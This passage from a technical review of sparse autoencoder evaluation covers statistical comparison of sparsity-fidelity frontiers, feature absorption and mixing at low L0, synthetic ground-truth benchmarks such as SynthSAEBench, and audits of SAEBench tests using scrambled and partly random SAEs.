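The most direct remedy is to repeat the experiment, but the repeats have to include the source of noise that matters. If researchers train a design $R$ times and evaluate each SAE with $S$ seeds, the variance of the design's average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{reseed}}^2}{RS}.$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.010 between training runs and 0.009 between reseeded evaluations of the same SAE. The average of nine evaluations of one SAE then has a standard deviation of 0.0104. Three evaluations of each of three SAEs, also nine in total, bring it down to 0.0065. Reseeding the evaluation of a single SAE can never bring it below 0.010.

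Training an SAE usually takes longer than testing it. In Chanin's audit, a 300-million-token training run took about three hours on one H100 (a high-end AI chip), while most of the tests took 20 to 40 minutes. A version of *SAEBench* with three training seeds would need more than 600 SAEs instead of just over 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that running enough seeds is often infeasible for SAEs on real language models. On their synthetic data, where training an SAE takes only 15 to 20 minutes, they ran five seeds at each L0, and for most designs the spread was too small to see on the plot.

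Repeated training runs are most useful for comparing designs that nearly tie. Halving the gap between two designs quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it, so it makes sense to train every design once or twice and save the remaining runs for close comparisons that affect which designs are on the frontier.

### Paired tests

A paired test compares two methods on the same test items and analyses the differences, which removes the variation that comes from some items being harder than others. For example, two SAEs might have these probing accuracies on five datasets:

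| Dataset | SAE A | SAE B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

A's average accuracy is higher by 0.02. If we ignore the pairing, the standard error of that difference is 0.085, because accuracy varies so much between datasets, and the difference looks like noise. If we instead subtract the two scores within each dataset and average the results, the standard error is only 0.003, so the difference is more than six standard errors.

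On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang found that two models with an accuracy of around 50% must differ by 11 percentage points to be distinguishable in an unpaired test with one answer per question. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Pairing requires no extra runs when both SAEs have already run on the same data, so there is little reason not to use it. However, a paired test of one SAE from each design can show only that one of these two SAEs beats the other, not that its design is better. Another training run of either design could reverse the result.

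### Bootstrapped frontiers and attainment surfaces

Bootstrapping extends the error bar to a whole frontier. Researchers draw a new test set from the original one, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. They rescore every SAE on the new set, rebuild each design's frontier and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. Using the same draw for every design keeps the comparison paired. If design A's frontier covers design B's in 970 of the 1,000 draws, A's lead probably doesn't depend on a few test items.

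The bootstrap reflects only the variation in what researchers resample. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) attributes the randomness of an estimated frontier to both the finite test set and the imperfect prediction model. Redrawing test items reproduces only the randomness from the test set. To include training-run randomness, researchers would also have to resample training runs, but three runs per design allow only ten different samples, too few for a trustworthy error bar.

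Computing an attainment surface requires repeated runs. The attainment function gives the share of runs that reach a given target, such as an L0 of at most 60 with an unexplained variance of at most 0.20. If researchers train one SAE design at three levels of sparsity and repeat the whole sweep three times, the function gives the share of sweeps in which at least one SAE meets both limits. *HW-GPT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of language model designs, uses this function to compare frontiers from different random seeds.

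| L0 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 60 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 160 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Two of the three runs reach the target, so its attainment is 2/3. The 50% attainment surface joins the medians, and *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Search-Based Software Engineering for Software Product Lines* (2014) treats it as the counterpart of an ordinary median. Higher percentages give a pessimistic frontier, and lower percentages give an optimistic one. But the surface describes each target separately. In this example, no single run matches the median at all three levels, so a user who trains one sweep can expect to fall short of the median at one or more levels.

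*Demonstrating the Feasibility of Automatic Game Balancing* (2016) describes a relative of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that can be used to check whether two designs have different attainment functions. For SAEs, the difficulty is again the small number of runs. One common way to get a p-value is to reshuffle the runs between the designs and count how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. With three runs of each design, there are only 20 ways to split them, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. With four runs of each, there are 70 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03.

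### Testing dominance across datasets

*Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) combines several measures with a statistical test, without requiring anyone to choose weights. GSD stands for generalised stochastic dominance. One method dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high under every reasonable utility function, and higher under at least one. A reasonable function respects the order of the scores and, for numerical measures such as accuracy, the sizes of the differences. The GSD-front contains the methods that no other method dominates.

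In their example, two classifiers have these results on four datasets:

| Dataset | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75, slow | 0.99, slow |
| 2 | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast |
| 3 | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast |
| 4 | 0.96, slow | 0.75, slow |

Each classifier wins on some datasets, so neither dominates the other in the ordinary sense. But if the datasets are a random sample of future problems, only the overall distribution of results matters. Both classifiers have the same fast results, and the slow ones are 0.75 and 0.96 for the first and 0.75 and 0.99 for the second, so the second dominates. Jansen and colleagues prove that every method on the GSD-front is also on the ordinary frontier, so using the GSD-front can only narrow the choice.

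One study compared seven classifiers on 80 datasets by accuracy, training time and prediction time. All seven were on the ordinary frontier, but only three were on the GSD-front estimated from the data. The study also tested whether any competitor dominated a support vector machine, one of the four excluded classifiers. The test assumes that a competitor dominates the method and looks for evidence against this. It ruled out dominance by four of the six competitors, and this conclusion would have held even if the results on up to seven datasets had been changed arbitrarily.

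Passing this test shows that a method is not dominated, but not that it is best. The test also needs many datasets that resemble a random sample of the problems people care about. The 113 datasets in sae-probes might be enough, but the two in SCR or TPP are not. Because the test treats the datasets as the source of randomness, applying it to one trained SAE per design would ignore variation between training runs.

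## Does a better sparsity-fidelity frontier mean that the true features have been found?

A better frontier does not prove that an SAE has found a model's true features. Even with only two features, a dictionary of wrong directions can be sparser than the correct one and just as accurate. Experiments on artificial data, where researchers know the features because they chose them, show that training often produces such dictionaries. In some of these experiments, though, the designs with better fidelity also recovered more of the true features.

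### A wrong dictionary that dominates the correct one

Suppose a model has two perpendicular features, $u$ and $v$, which each have a strength of 1 whenever they fire. Feature $v$ fires on half of the inputs on which $u$ fires, and never without $u$. The activation is therefore $u$ on half of those inputs and $u + v$ on the other half.

The correct dictionary has one latent along $u$ and one along $v$. A second dictionary has one latent along $u$ and one along the blend $(u + v)/\sqrt{2}$.

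| | Correct dictionary | Blended dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active on $u$ | $u$ at 1 | $u$ at 1 |
| Latents active on $u + v$ | $u$ at 1, $v$ at 1 | blend at 1.41 |
| Average L0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Average L1 | 1.5 | 1.21 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |

The blended dictionary dominates the correct one, and it also has a lower loss under the original SAE objective because its L1 is lower. An ordinary encoder can produce these latents. With $u$ and $v$ as the axes, encoder weights of (1, −1) for the $u$ latent and (0, 1.41) for the blend give exactly the values in the table. If each dictionary can use only one latent per input, the correct one has to drop a feature whenever both are present. Its average squared error rises to 0.5, while the blended dictionary's error stays at zero.

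The $u$ latent in the blended dictionary is off on half of the inputs where $u$ is present, so it would be a poor detector of $u$. Steering with the blended latent would add both $u$ and $v$. No information is lost, since one of the two latents is always active when $u$ is present, but a user would have to know to check both.

### Feature absorption

This is the feature absorption described earlier, with $u$ as "starts with S" and $v$ as "short". It can happen whenever one concept implies another. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, an SAE may learn one latent for pigs and another for mammals other than pigs. If dogs and whales also have their own latents, the "mammal" latent may fire only on the remaining mammals. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from 2026, therefore warns that a general concept may be present even when its latent does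 not fire.

Absorption also occurs in SAEs trained on real language models. Karvonen and colleagues test for it by looking for tokens on which the main latents for a first letter fail to represent that letter and other latents compensate. When they widened their SAEs from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, loss recovered generally improved for every design, but absorption got worse, if only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Extra width therefore improved the frontier while making many latents less reliable as detectors.

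If $v$ fired every time $u$ did, the only activation would be $u + v$, and nothing in the data would show that it had two parts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that no training objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate such features without further assumptions.

### When L0 is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that milder correlations can also lead an SAE to mix features if its L0 is too low. They built a toy model with 50 perpendicular features whose firings were randomly correlated. On average, 11 features fired at once, so the true L0 was 11. They trained BatchTopK SAEs at various L0s and compared them with a ground-truth SAE, whose directions they set to the true features.

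At an L0 of 11, the trained SAE learned the true features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every one of its latents mixed several features, yet its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the ground-truth SAE. Trained SAEs also reconstructed better than the ground-truth SAE at other L0s below 11, so anyone relying on the standard sparsity-fidelity plot in that range would reject the correct dictionary. At an L0 of 18, the trained SAE also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct.

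In a smaller model with five features and a true L0 of 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso initialized an SAE with the correct dictionary and trained it at an L0 of 1.8, which moved it away from that dictionary. Each latent picked up a positive amount of any feature that tended to fire with its own, and a negative amount of any feature that tended not to. Similarly, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of a Harry Potter feature if the two tend not to fire together.

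They also prove that low L0 creates this pressure. Suppose features $i$ and $j$ are both present, with strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, but the limit on L0 leaves out the latent for $j$. If the latent for $i$ tilts slightly towards $j$, to the direction $(f_i + \varepsilon f_j)/\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}$, the squared error is

$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2}.$$

With both strengths at 1, a tilt of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowers this error from 1 to 0.80. On inputs where $i$ fires alone, the same tilt adds an error of only 0.01. For small tilts, the reduction is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and the added error to $\varepsilon^2$. Some small tilt therefore lowers the average error if any inputs have more active features than the limit allows.

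The proof covers SAEs without biases, and it implies that even uncorrelated features should mix. They did not mix in the five-feature experiment, probably because those SAEs had biases. A bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, and the SAE then gains from mixing features only if they are correlated.

In the 50-feature model, a wrong dictionary looks better than the correct one on the plot only below the true L0. In the case of $u$ and $v$, a wrong dictionary looks better even when the correct one has all the latents it needs.

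Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0, because latents that mix in the same features point in more similar directions. For SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity rose sharply below an L0 of roughly 200, and sparse probing scores peaked near the same point. Most of the public SAEs they checked have an L0 below 100, and the range of 50 to 150 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend is also below 200.

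This evidence is indirect. Some of the similarity curves are nearly flat over a wide range, so they are better for ruling out a very low L0 than for identifying the right one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others in the same SAE. If so, no single L0 would be correct.

### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

*SynthSAEBench* tests SAEs on a larger and more realistic set of artificial activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave it 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so the features have to overlap. A few fire often, but most fire rarely, and about 34 are active on average. About two-thirds belong to 128 trees in which a feature can fire only if its parent does, and only one child of a parent can fire at a time. The firings are also weakly correlated. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models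 probably have fewer latents than the model has features.

One of the benchmark's recovery measures is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, which compares directions. It pairs latents with true features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. For $L$ latents with directions $w_j$ and $N$ features with directions $d_i$, all of length 1,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{\text{pairs } (i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|.$$

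The other main measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of each latent's precision and recall as a detector of the feature it matches best. The correct dictionary for $u$ and $v$ scores 1 on both measures. The blended dictionary has an MCC of 0.85. Its $u$ latent has perfect precision but a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0s from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1, while Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor explained variance. This pattern persisted when they changed the correlations, the firing rates, the variation in feature strength and the depth of the trees. They did not report a version without trees, so these tests don't show how much of Matryoshka's lead depends on hierarchy.

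The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained on the same kind of activations averaged 0.974. The probes had an advantage because they learned from labels and used a threshold tuned for each feature, whereas an SAE latent counted as firing whenever it was above zero. Still, the probes' score shows that the activations contain enough information to detect nearly every firing of these features. Changing L0 did not close the gap, because a higher L0 improved recall but lowered precision.

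### Better reconstruction from overlapping features

To find out why Matching Pursuit reconstructs so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 with the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, which should make the activations harder to break down into features. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for the other designs but rose for Matching Pursuit, even though its MCC and F1 fell.

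Matching Pursuit chooses each latent to fit the remaining error. When many directions overlap, one of them will often fit part of the error by chance, even if its feature is absent. Choosing it improves the reconstruction but adds a false detection. A simple linear encoder is less able to use these chance matches, which may be one reason it has been hard to replace with more sophisticated encoders.

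This result casts more doubt on the standard plot than an SAE with low fidelity and poor recovery would. Under heavy overlap, the same cause improved Matching Pursuit's position on the plot and made its latents less trustworthy.

### High fidelity with few features recovered

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports even lower recovery in a simpler test. The test used 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, which fired independently, with an average of 20 active at once. Every SAE had the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct target L0 (20).

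When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

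They then made some features much rarer than others, as is typical of real data. All four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71 and were at almost the same point on the standard plot, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%.

Most of the recovered features were common. The rarest features in this test fired on about one in 300,000 inputs and the most common on about one in 16. At equal strength, one of the rarest features contributes about 20,000 times less to the variance than one of the most common, so an SAE that misses the rare feature loses almost no fidelity. This is a particular problem for anyone looking for rare behaviour.

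### Why the studies disagree about Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery in *SynthSAEBench* but were among the worst in the simpler test. Hierarchy may explain the difference. The Matryoshka loss encourages some latents to represent general concepts, which should help when features form trees, but the simpler data had no trees.

However, Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on the *SynthSAEBench* data, and Matryoshka again had the lowest recovery. Recovery here is the average similarity between true features and their closest latents.

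| Design | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

The data alone therefore can't explain the disagreement. Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left ordinary TopK SAEs out of their comparison. The real conflict is over whether Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

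Differences in training are a plausible cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs had many dead latents at low L0, so they changed the part of the loss that revives them. This improved recovery, most of all at low L0. Korznikov and colleagues instead reused the settings from their simpler test. In *SAEBench*, a better training recipe had already reversed the absorption result for ReLU SAEs, so training could matter here too.

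The recovery measures also differ. A measure based on the closest latent to each true feature penalises an SAE for every feature it misses, whereas MCC for a narrow SAE includes only as many pairs as the SAE has latents. Training Matryoshka SAEs with both recipes and scoring them on both measures would show whether the difference in recipe or in measure matters.

The table also contains evidence in favour of the frontier. At $k$ = 20, explained variance and recovery rank the four designs in the same order. At $k$ = 100, only JumpReLU and BatchTopK swap ranks, and they are nearly tied on both measures. The design with the best fidelity also had the best recovery. The fidelity score is a much weaker guide to how good recovery is, since Matryoshka explained 84% of the variance at $k$ = 100 with a recovery of only 0.375. The comparison also leaves out Matching Pursuit, the design whose fidelity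 was most misleading in *SynthSAEBench*.

### What synthetic data can establish

All of these experiments assume that features are directions that add up to an activation, but some concepts in real models may not work that way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that they had to guess the number of features, their correlations, and the amount of hierarchy and overlap, and that real networks may have important properties that nobody has thought to include.

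They answer that their benchmark is a best case. SAEs are designed on the assumption that features are linear, so a design that fails when this assumption is true is unlikely to work on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that adding correlations to their independent features would only make the task harder.

These replies are too strong, because artificial data can be harder than real data in other ways. In *SynthSAEBench*, a feature's largest overlap with any other feature averages about 0.15. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would need about a billion features to have that much overlap. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the average largest overlap is roughly 0.36. Low recovery under those conditions may be weak evidence about a real model with less overlap. Korznikov and colleagues regard TopK's success as an artefact of the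 simple setup, because TopK did not clearly beat baselines with partly random components on real activations.

The experiments are much stronger as counterexamples. One realistic case is enough to refute the claim that better fidelity at a given L0 always means better features, and Matching Pursuit provides one. The experiments can't establish how often this happens in language models. However, *SynthSAEBench* reproduces some patterns from real models, such as Matryoshka's good benchmark scores despite its weaker reconstruction, which makes it less likely that the problem exists only in artificial data.

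### Is a good frontier even necessary?

Karvonen and colleagues call the sparsity-fidelity curve "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs, accepting that an SAE can have good fidelity and bad features. But if "necessary" means that an SAE with the true features must be on the frontier, the example of $u$ and $v$ shows that the claim is false. Both dictionaries have no error, but the correct one has an L0 of 1.5 and the blended one has an L0 of 1.0, so the correct one is not on the frontier.

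A weaker, more defensible requirement is that an SAE reach a minimum fidelity when its L0 is high. If a model's activations are sums of features, a dictionary containing all of them should reconstruct the activations almost perfectly once its L0 is high enough. An SAE that still leaves a large error at a high L0 must then be missing something or have a poor encoder. This requirement does not imply that, among SAEs above the minimum, those with higher fidelity are better.

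Even this minimum applies only to complete dictionaries. An SAE with 4,096 correct latents for 16,384 features leaves out 12,288 of them, and it could reduce its error by mixing some of those into its latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on their 50-feature model, the latents contained parts of the missing features even at the best L0. A low score can therefore mean that an SAE represents a limited set of features correctly, without mixing the missing ones into its latents.

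A very low fidelity score is still a useful warning, since it may indicate dead latents or a failed training run. Discarding every design that another one dominates on sparsity and fidelity is much riskier. On *SynthSAEBench*, this would have meant keeping Matching Pursuit and discarding Matryoshka, the design that best recovered the true features.

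## Does the frontier predict other benchmark scores, and can those scores be trusted?

The sparsity-fidelity frontier only partly predicts how SAEs score on other tests. In *SAEBench*, the design with the worst frontier also scored badly on most of the other tests, but the design that scored best on most of them had a mediocre frontier. Some of those tests have serious flaws. One ranks a perfect dictionary below many imperfect ones, and others give similar scores to ordinary SAEs and to SAEs with partly random weights.

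### What the tests measure

Besides loss recovered, *SAEBench* has seven tests. One of them, autointerp, uses a language model to measure whether people could understand the latents. The model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description of the latent. It then uses the description to predict which of 14 new texts activate the latent. Four of the 14 do, and the other ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents. A model that always answered "no" would score about 0.71 if none of the random texts activated the latent, so a score of 0.80 is only about 0.09 above that baseline.

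Sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a biography describes a nurse. For each question, researchers find the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then train a classifier on that latent alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts. Other versions use the two or five latents that differ most.

The absorption test uses the first letters of words. Researchers train a probe to find the model's direction for "starts with S", then measure how much of an activation along that direction comes from the main "starts with S" latents and how much from others. If the main latent contributes 0.2 on the token "short" and the "short" latent contributes 0.8, the absorption score for that token is 0.8.

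The other four tests change the latents and measure the effect. In the unlearning test, researchers choose latents that fire often on texts about dangerous biology and rarely on ordinary text, and set them to negative values whenever they fire. The score depends on how far the model's accuracy falls on biology questions while it keeps at least 99% accuracy on unrelated subjects.

RAVEL tests whether researchers can edit one fact without disturbing others. They copy selected latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", then check whether the model now places Paris in Japan (the cause score) and still gives French as the language spoken in Paris (the isolation score). The overall score is the average of the two.

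Spurious correlation removal, or SCR, starts with a biased classifier. Researchers train it to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. They then set the latents most associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced group. The score is

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{before}}},$$

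where $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the classifier's accuracy before and after this change, and $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and the unbiased classifier reaches 0.90, SCR is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) doesn't need biased data. Researchers train a separate probe for each of several professions, then zero the latents that matter most for one profession. The score is the drop in that profession's probe accuracy minus the average drop for the other probes. If zeroing the "attorney" latents lowers the attorney probe's accuracy by 0.30 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.05 on average, TPP is 0.25.

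### Which designs win

Karvonen and colleagues ran these tests on seven SAE designs and based their main conclusions on SAEs with about 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. They led by 30% to 40% on absorption and SCR, but ranked fifth of seven on the frontier at low L0.

The lead of Matryoshka SAEs is clearest at L0s between 40 and 200, and above 200 they are often no better than the rest. Their advantage on SCR also disappears on the smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think this model represents professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work. That is plausible, but they still found the SCR advantage on only one model, Gemma-2-2B.

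The frontier was a better guide to the weakest design. ReLU SAEs had the lowest fidelity, and every other design also beat them on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. But ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the best single-latent probing scores, and ReLU SAEs were about as good as the others at unlearning. In the middle of the ranking, Gated SAEs reconstructed activations better than P-anneal SAEs but had more absorption.

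### The best L0 and width depend on the test

RAVEL and TPP scores were highest at L0s above 400, well outside the usual range of 20 to 200. SCR and sparse probing scores were highest at moderate L0s, and autointerp scores were often highest at low ones. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent, which would make it harder to change one concept alone. This fits the toy experiments in which SAEs mixed features when their L0 was too low. But SCR scores did not peak at high L0s, even though SCR is closely related to TPP.

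Widening the SAEs from about 4,000 latents to 65,000 improved fidelity and worsened absorption, as described earlier. It also improved autointerp scores and lowered SCR scores for most designs. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, at widths from about 16,000 to a million latents.

SCR may be lower because the test always removes the same number of latents, which is a smaller share of a wider dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues therefore varied the number from 5 to 500, and most designs still did worse when wider. They suspect feature splitting, in which a wide SAE replaces one general latent with several narrow ones. Matryoshka SAEs, which have to keep some general latents, mostly improved with width.

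Autointerp can miss another drawback of width. Suppose a latent fires on only 60% of the sentences that mention watermelons. The test's positive examples all come from that 60%, and random texts rarely mention watermelons, so the description "watermelons" would predict the latent's behaviour on the test almost perfectly.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested for this problem directly. They gave a language model texts that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested had an autointerp score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

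Flaws in the new texts did not cause these failures. Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Still, the 82 latents are only 6% of the 1,347, so latents with high autointerp scores usually did fire reliably.

Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as width increased, across seven SAE variants. The size of this decline is uncertain because they had to exclude rare latents and those that did not fire on shortened texts. This removed 51% of the latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a million, so the remaining latents may not be comparable across widths.

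### Checking the tests against known features

A mismatch between the frontier and another test is evidence against the frontier only if the other test measures quality well. Chanin checked three of the tests (sparse probing, TPP and SCR) by building artificial versions of them on *SynthSAEBench*, the artificial data with 16,384 known features. One probing task was to detect whether feature 1,347 was firing. He trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity.

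He then compared each test's ranking of the SAEs with their rankings by MCC and F1. MCC scores the latents' directions, and F1 scores their accuracy as detectors. The table gives the rank correlations for features common enough that a 4,096-latent SAE could be expected to learn them.

| Test | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
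| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracked MCC reasonably well. It tracked MCC even better (0.82) when the probe used 16 latents to detect combinations of features, including some that the SAE was too narrow to learn. Its main weakness was that scores could bunch near the maximum. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on detecting single features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing is therefore better for identifying poor SAEs than for telling good ones apart.

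TPP scores with 10 latents were unrelated to MCC, and SAEs that detected features better tended to score worse on TPP. The scores were more closely related to MCC when the test used features that the SAEs were too narrow to learn, even though there should have been no relation for those features. The result with 500 latents looks better, but 500 is one of the settings at which TPP scores fell during training.

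Among the trained SAEs, better ones tended to get higher SCR scores with 10 latents. But Chanin also tested a perfect dictionary, whose latents exactly matched the 4,096 most common features, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 50 or more latents, better SAEs tended to get lower scores.

One possible reason is that SCR removes a fixed number of latents. A perfect dictionary might hold a concept in a single latent, so removing ten would also remove nine others, some of which may carry information the classifier needs. An SAE that spreads the concept over ten latents would lose less of that information. Chanin did not test this, but it would also explain why results are worse when more latents are removed. Removing 500 latents takes out 12% of a 4,096-latent dictionary but less than 1% of one with 65,000, so the number at which SCR stops working may differ for real SAEs.

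### How general the failures are

Chanin repeated the checks on three variants of the artificial data, in which features fired more often, fired less often or varied more in strength. The correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 among the trained SAEs. He thinks this range is too wide to be noise from the choice of tasks. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, and the correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5. Much of the range could therefore come from having so few SAEs.

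For features the SAEs could learn, TPP's correlation with MCC was between 0.65 and 0.77 on the variants, compared with 0.18 on the main data. These figures include three deliberately damaged SAEs and the perfect dictionary, which are easier to rank than ordinary SAEs, but they still suggest that TPP's failure on the main data may not be typical. TPP's high reseed noise and falling scores during training strengthen the case against it.

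### What remains of Matryoshka's lead

Chanin advises researchers not to use SCR or TPP, two of the five measures that Matryoshka SAEs won. The other three are absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Of these, Chanin checked only sparse probing against known features. RAVEL needs a real language model, and Chanin left out the absorption test because it detects one specific fault and does not measure overall quality.

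The sparse probing win is also less secure because Karvonen and colleagues found that scores on this benchmark fell in a narrow range and did little to separate the designs. SCR and TPP both use only two datasets, one of biographies and one of Amazon reviews, and both are among the five datasets in sparse probing. The three wins are therefore not independent, since a design that happened to represent professions and product types well could do well on all of them.

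The SCR result still has some support. Karvonen and colleagues reported it with 20 latents removed, a setting at which the audit found that SCR still tracked MCC, and Matryoshka's lead was large. The TPP result has much less support.

The audit weakens the claim that Matryoshka is the best design more than it weakens the claim that the frontier predicts other qualities poorly. The second claim does not depend on SCR or TPP, because the absorption results include designs with better fidelity but worse absorption. Absorption is also a fault that clearly causes problems in practice.

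### Scrambled and random SAEs

Another way to check a test is to give it an SAE that should fail. Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent fired on the same inputs as before but had another latent's direction. He also built an SAE with entirely random weights and the same L0.

| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
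| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder ruins the reconstruction but doesn't affect sparse probing or autointerp scores, because both tests use only the latents' activations. A high score on either test is therefore not evidence that the latents' decoder directions are right. This is a problem for someone who plans to change the model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction, though not for someone who only wants a detector.

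Shuffling the decoder drops SCR and TPP to about zero, so they can detect a badly broken SAE. But researchers use them to rank working SAEs, and this result doesn't show that they can do that.

The random SAE shows how high an SAE can score without learning anything. It reached 0.744 on sparse probing, where guessing would give about 0.5, so the original SAE's 0.858 is only about 0.11 higher than random weights. The random SAE's autointerp score of 0.694 is close to what a judge could get by always answering "no".

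### SAEs with partly random weights

Korznikov and colleagues used a related check, but allowed part of each SAE to learn. They trained ordinary SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder version, the latents' directions are random and never change. Training can still adjust when each latent fires.
- In the frozen encoder version, the encoder weights are random and never change. Training can adjust only the thresholds for firing and the latents' directions.
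- In the soft-frozen decoder version, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

The restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones on the main results. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on autointerp, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (the RAVEL test). Their explained variance was 0.79, compared with 0.85.

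However, these figures come from more than one restricted SAE. The next table gives separate results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
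| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did poorly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but did worse at probing. No restricted version matched the fully trained SAE on every test.

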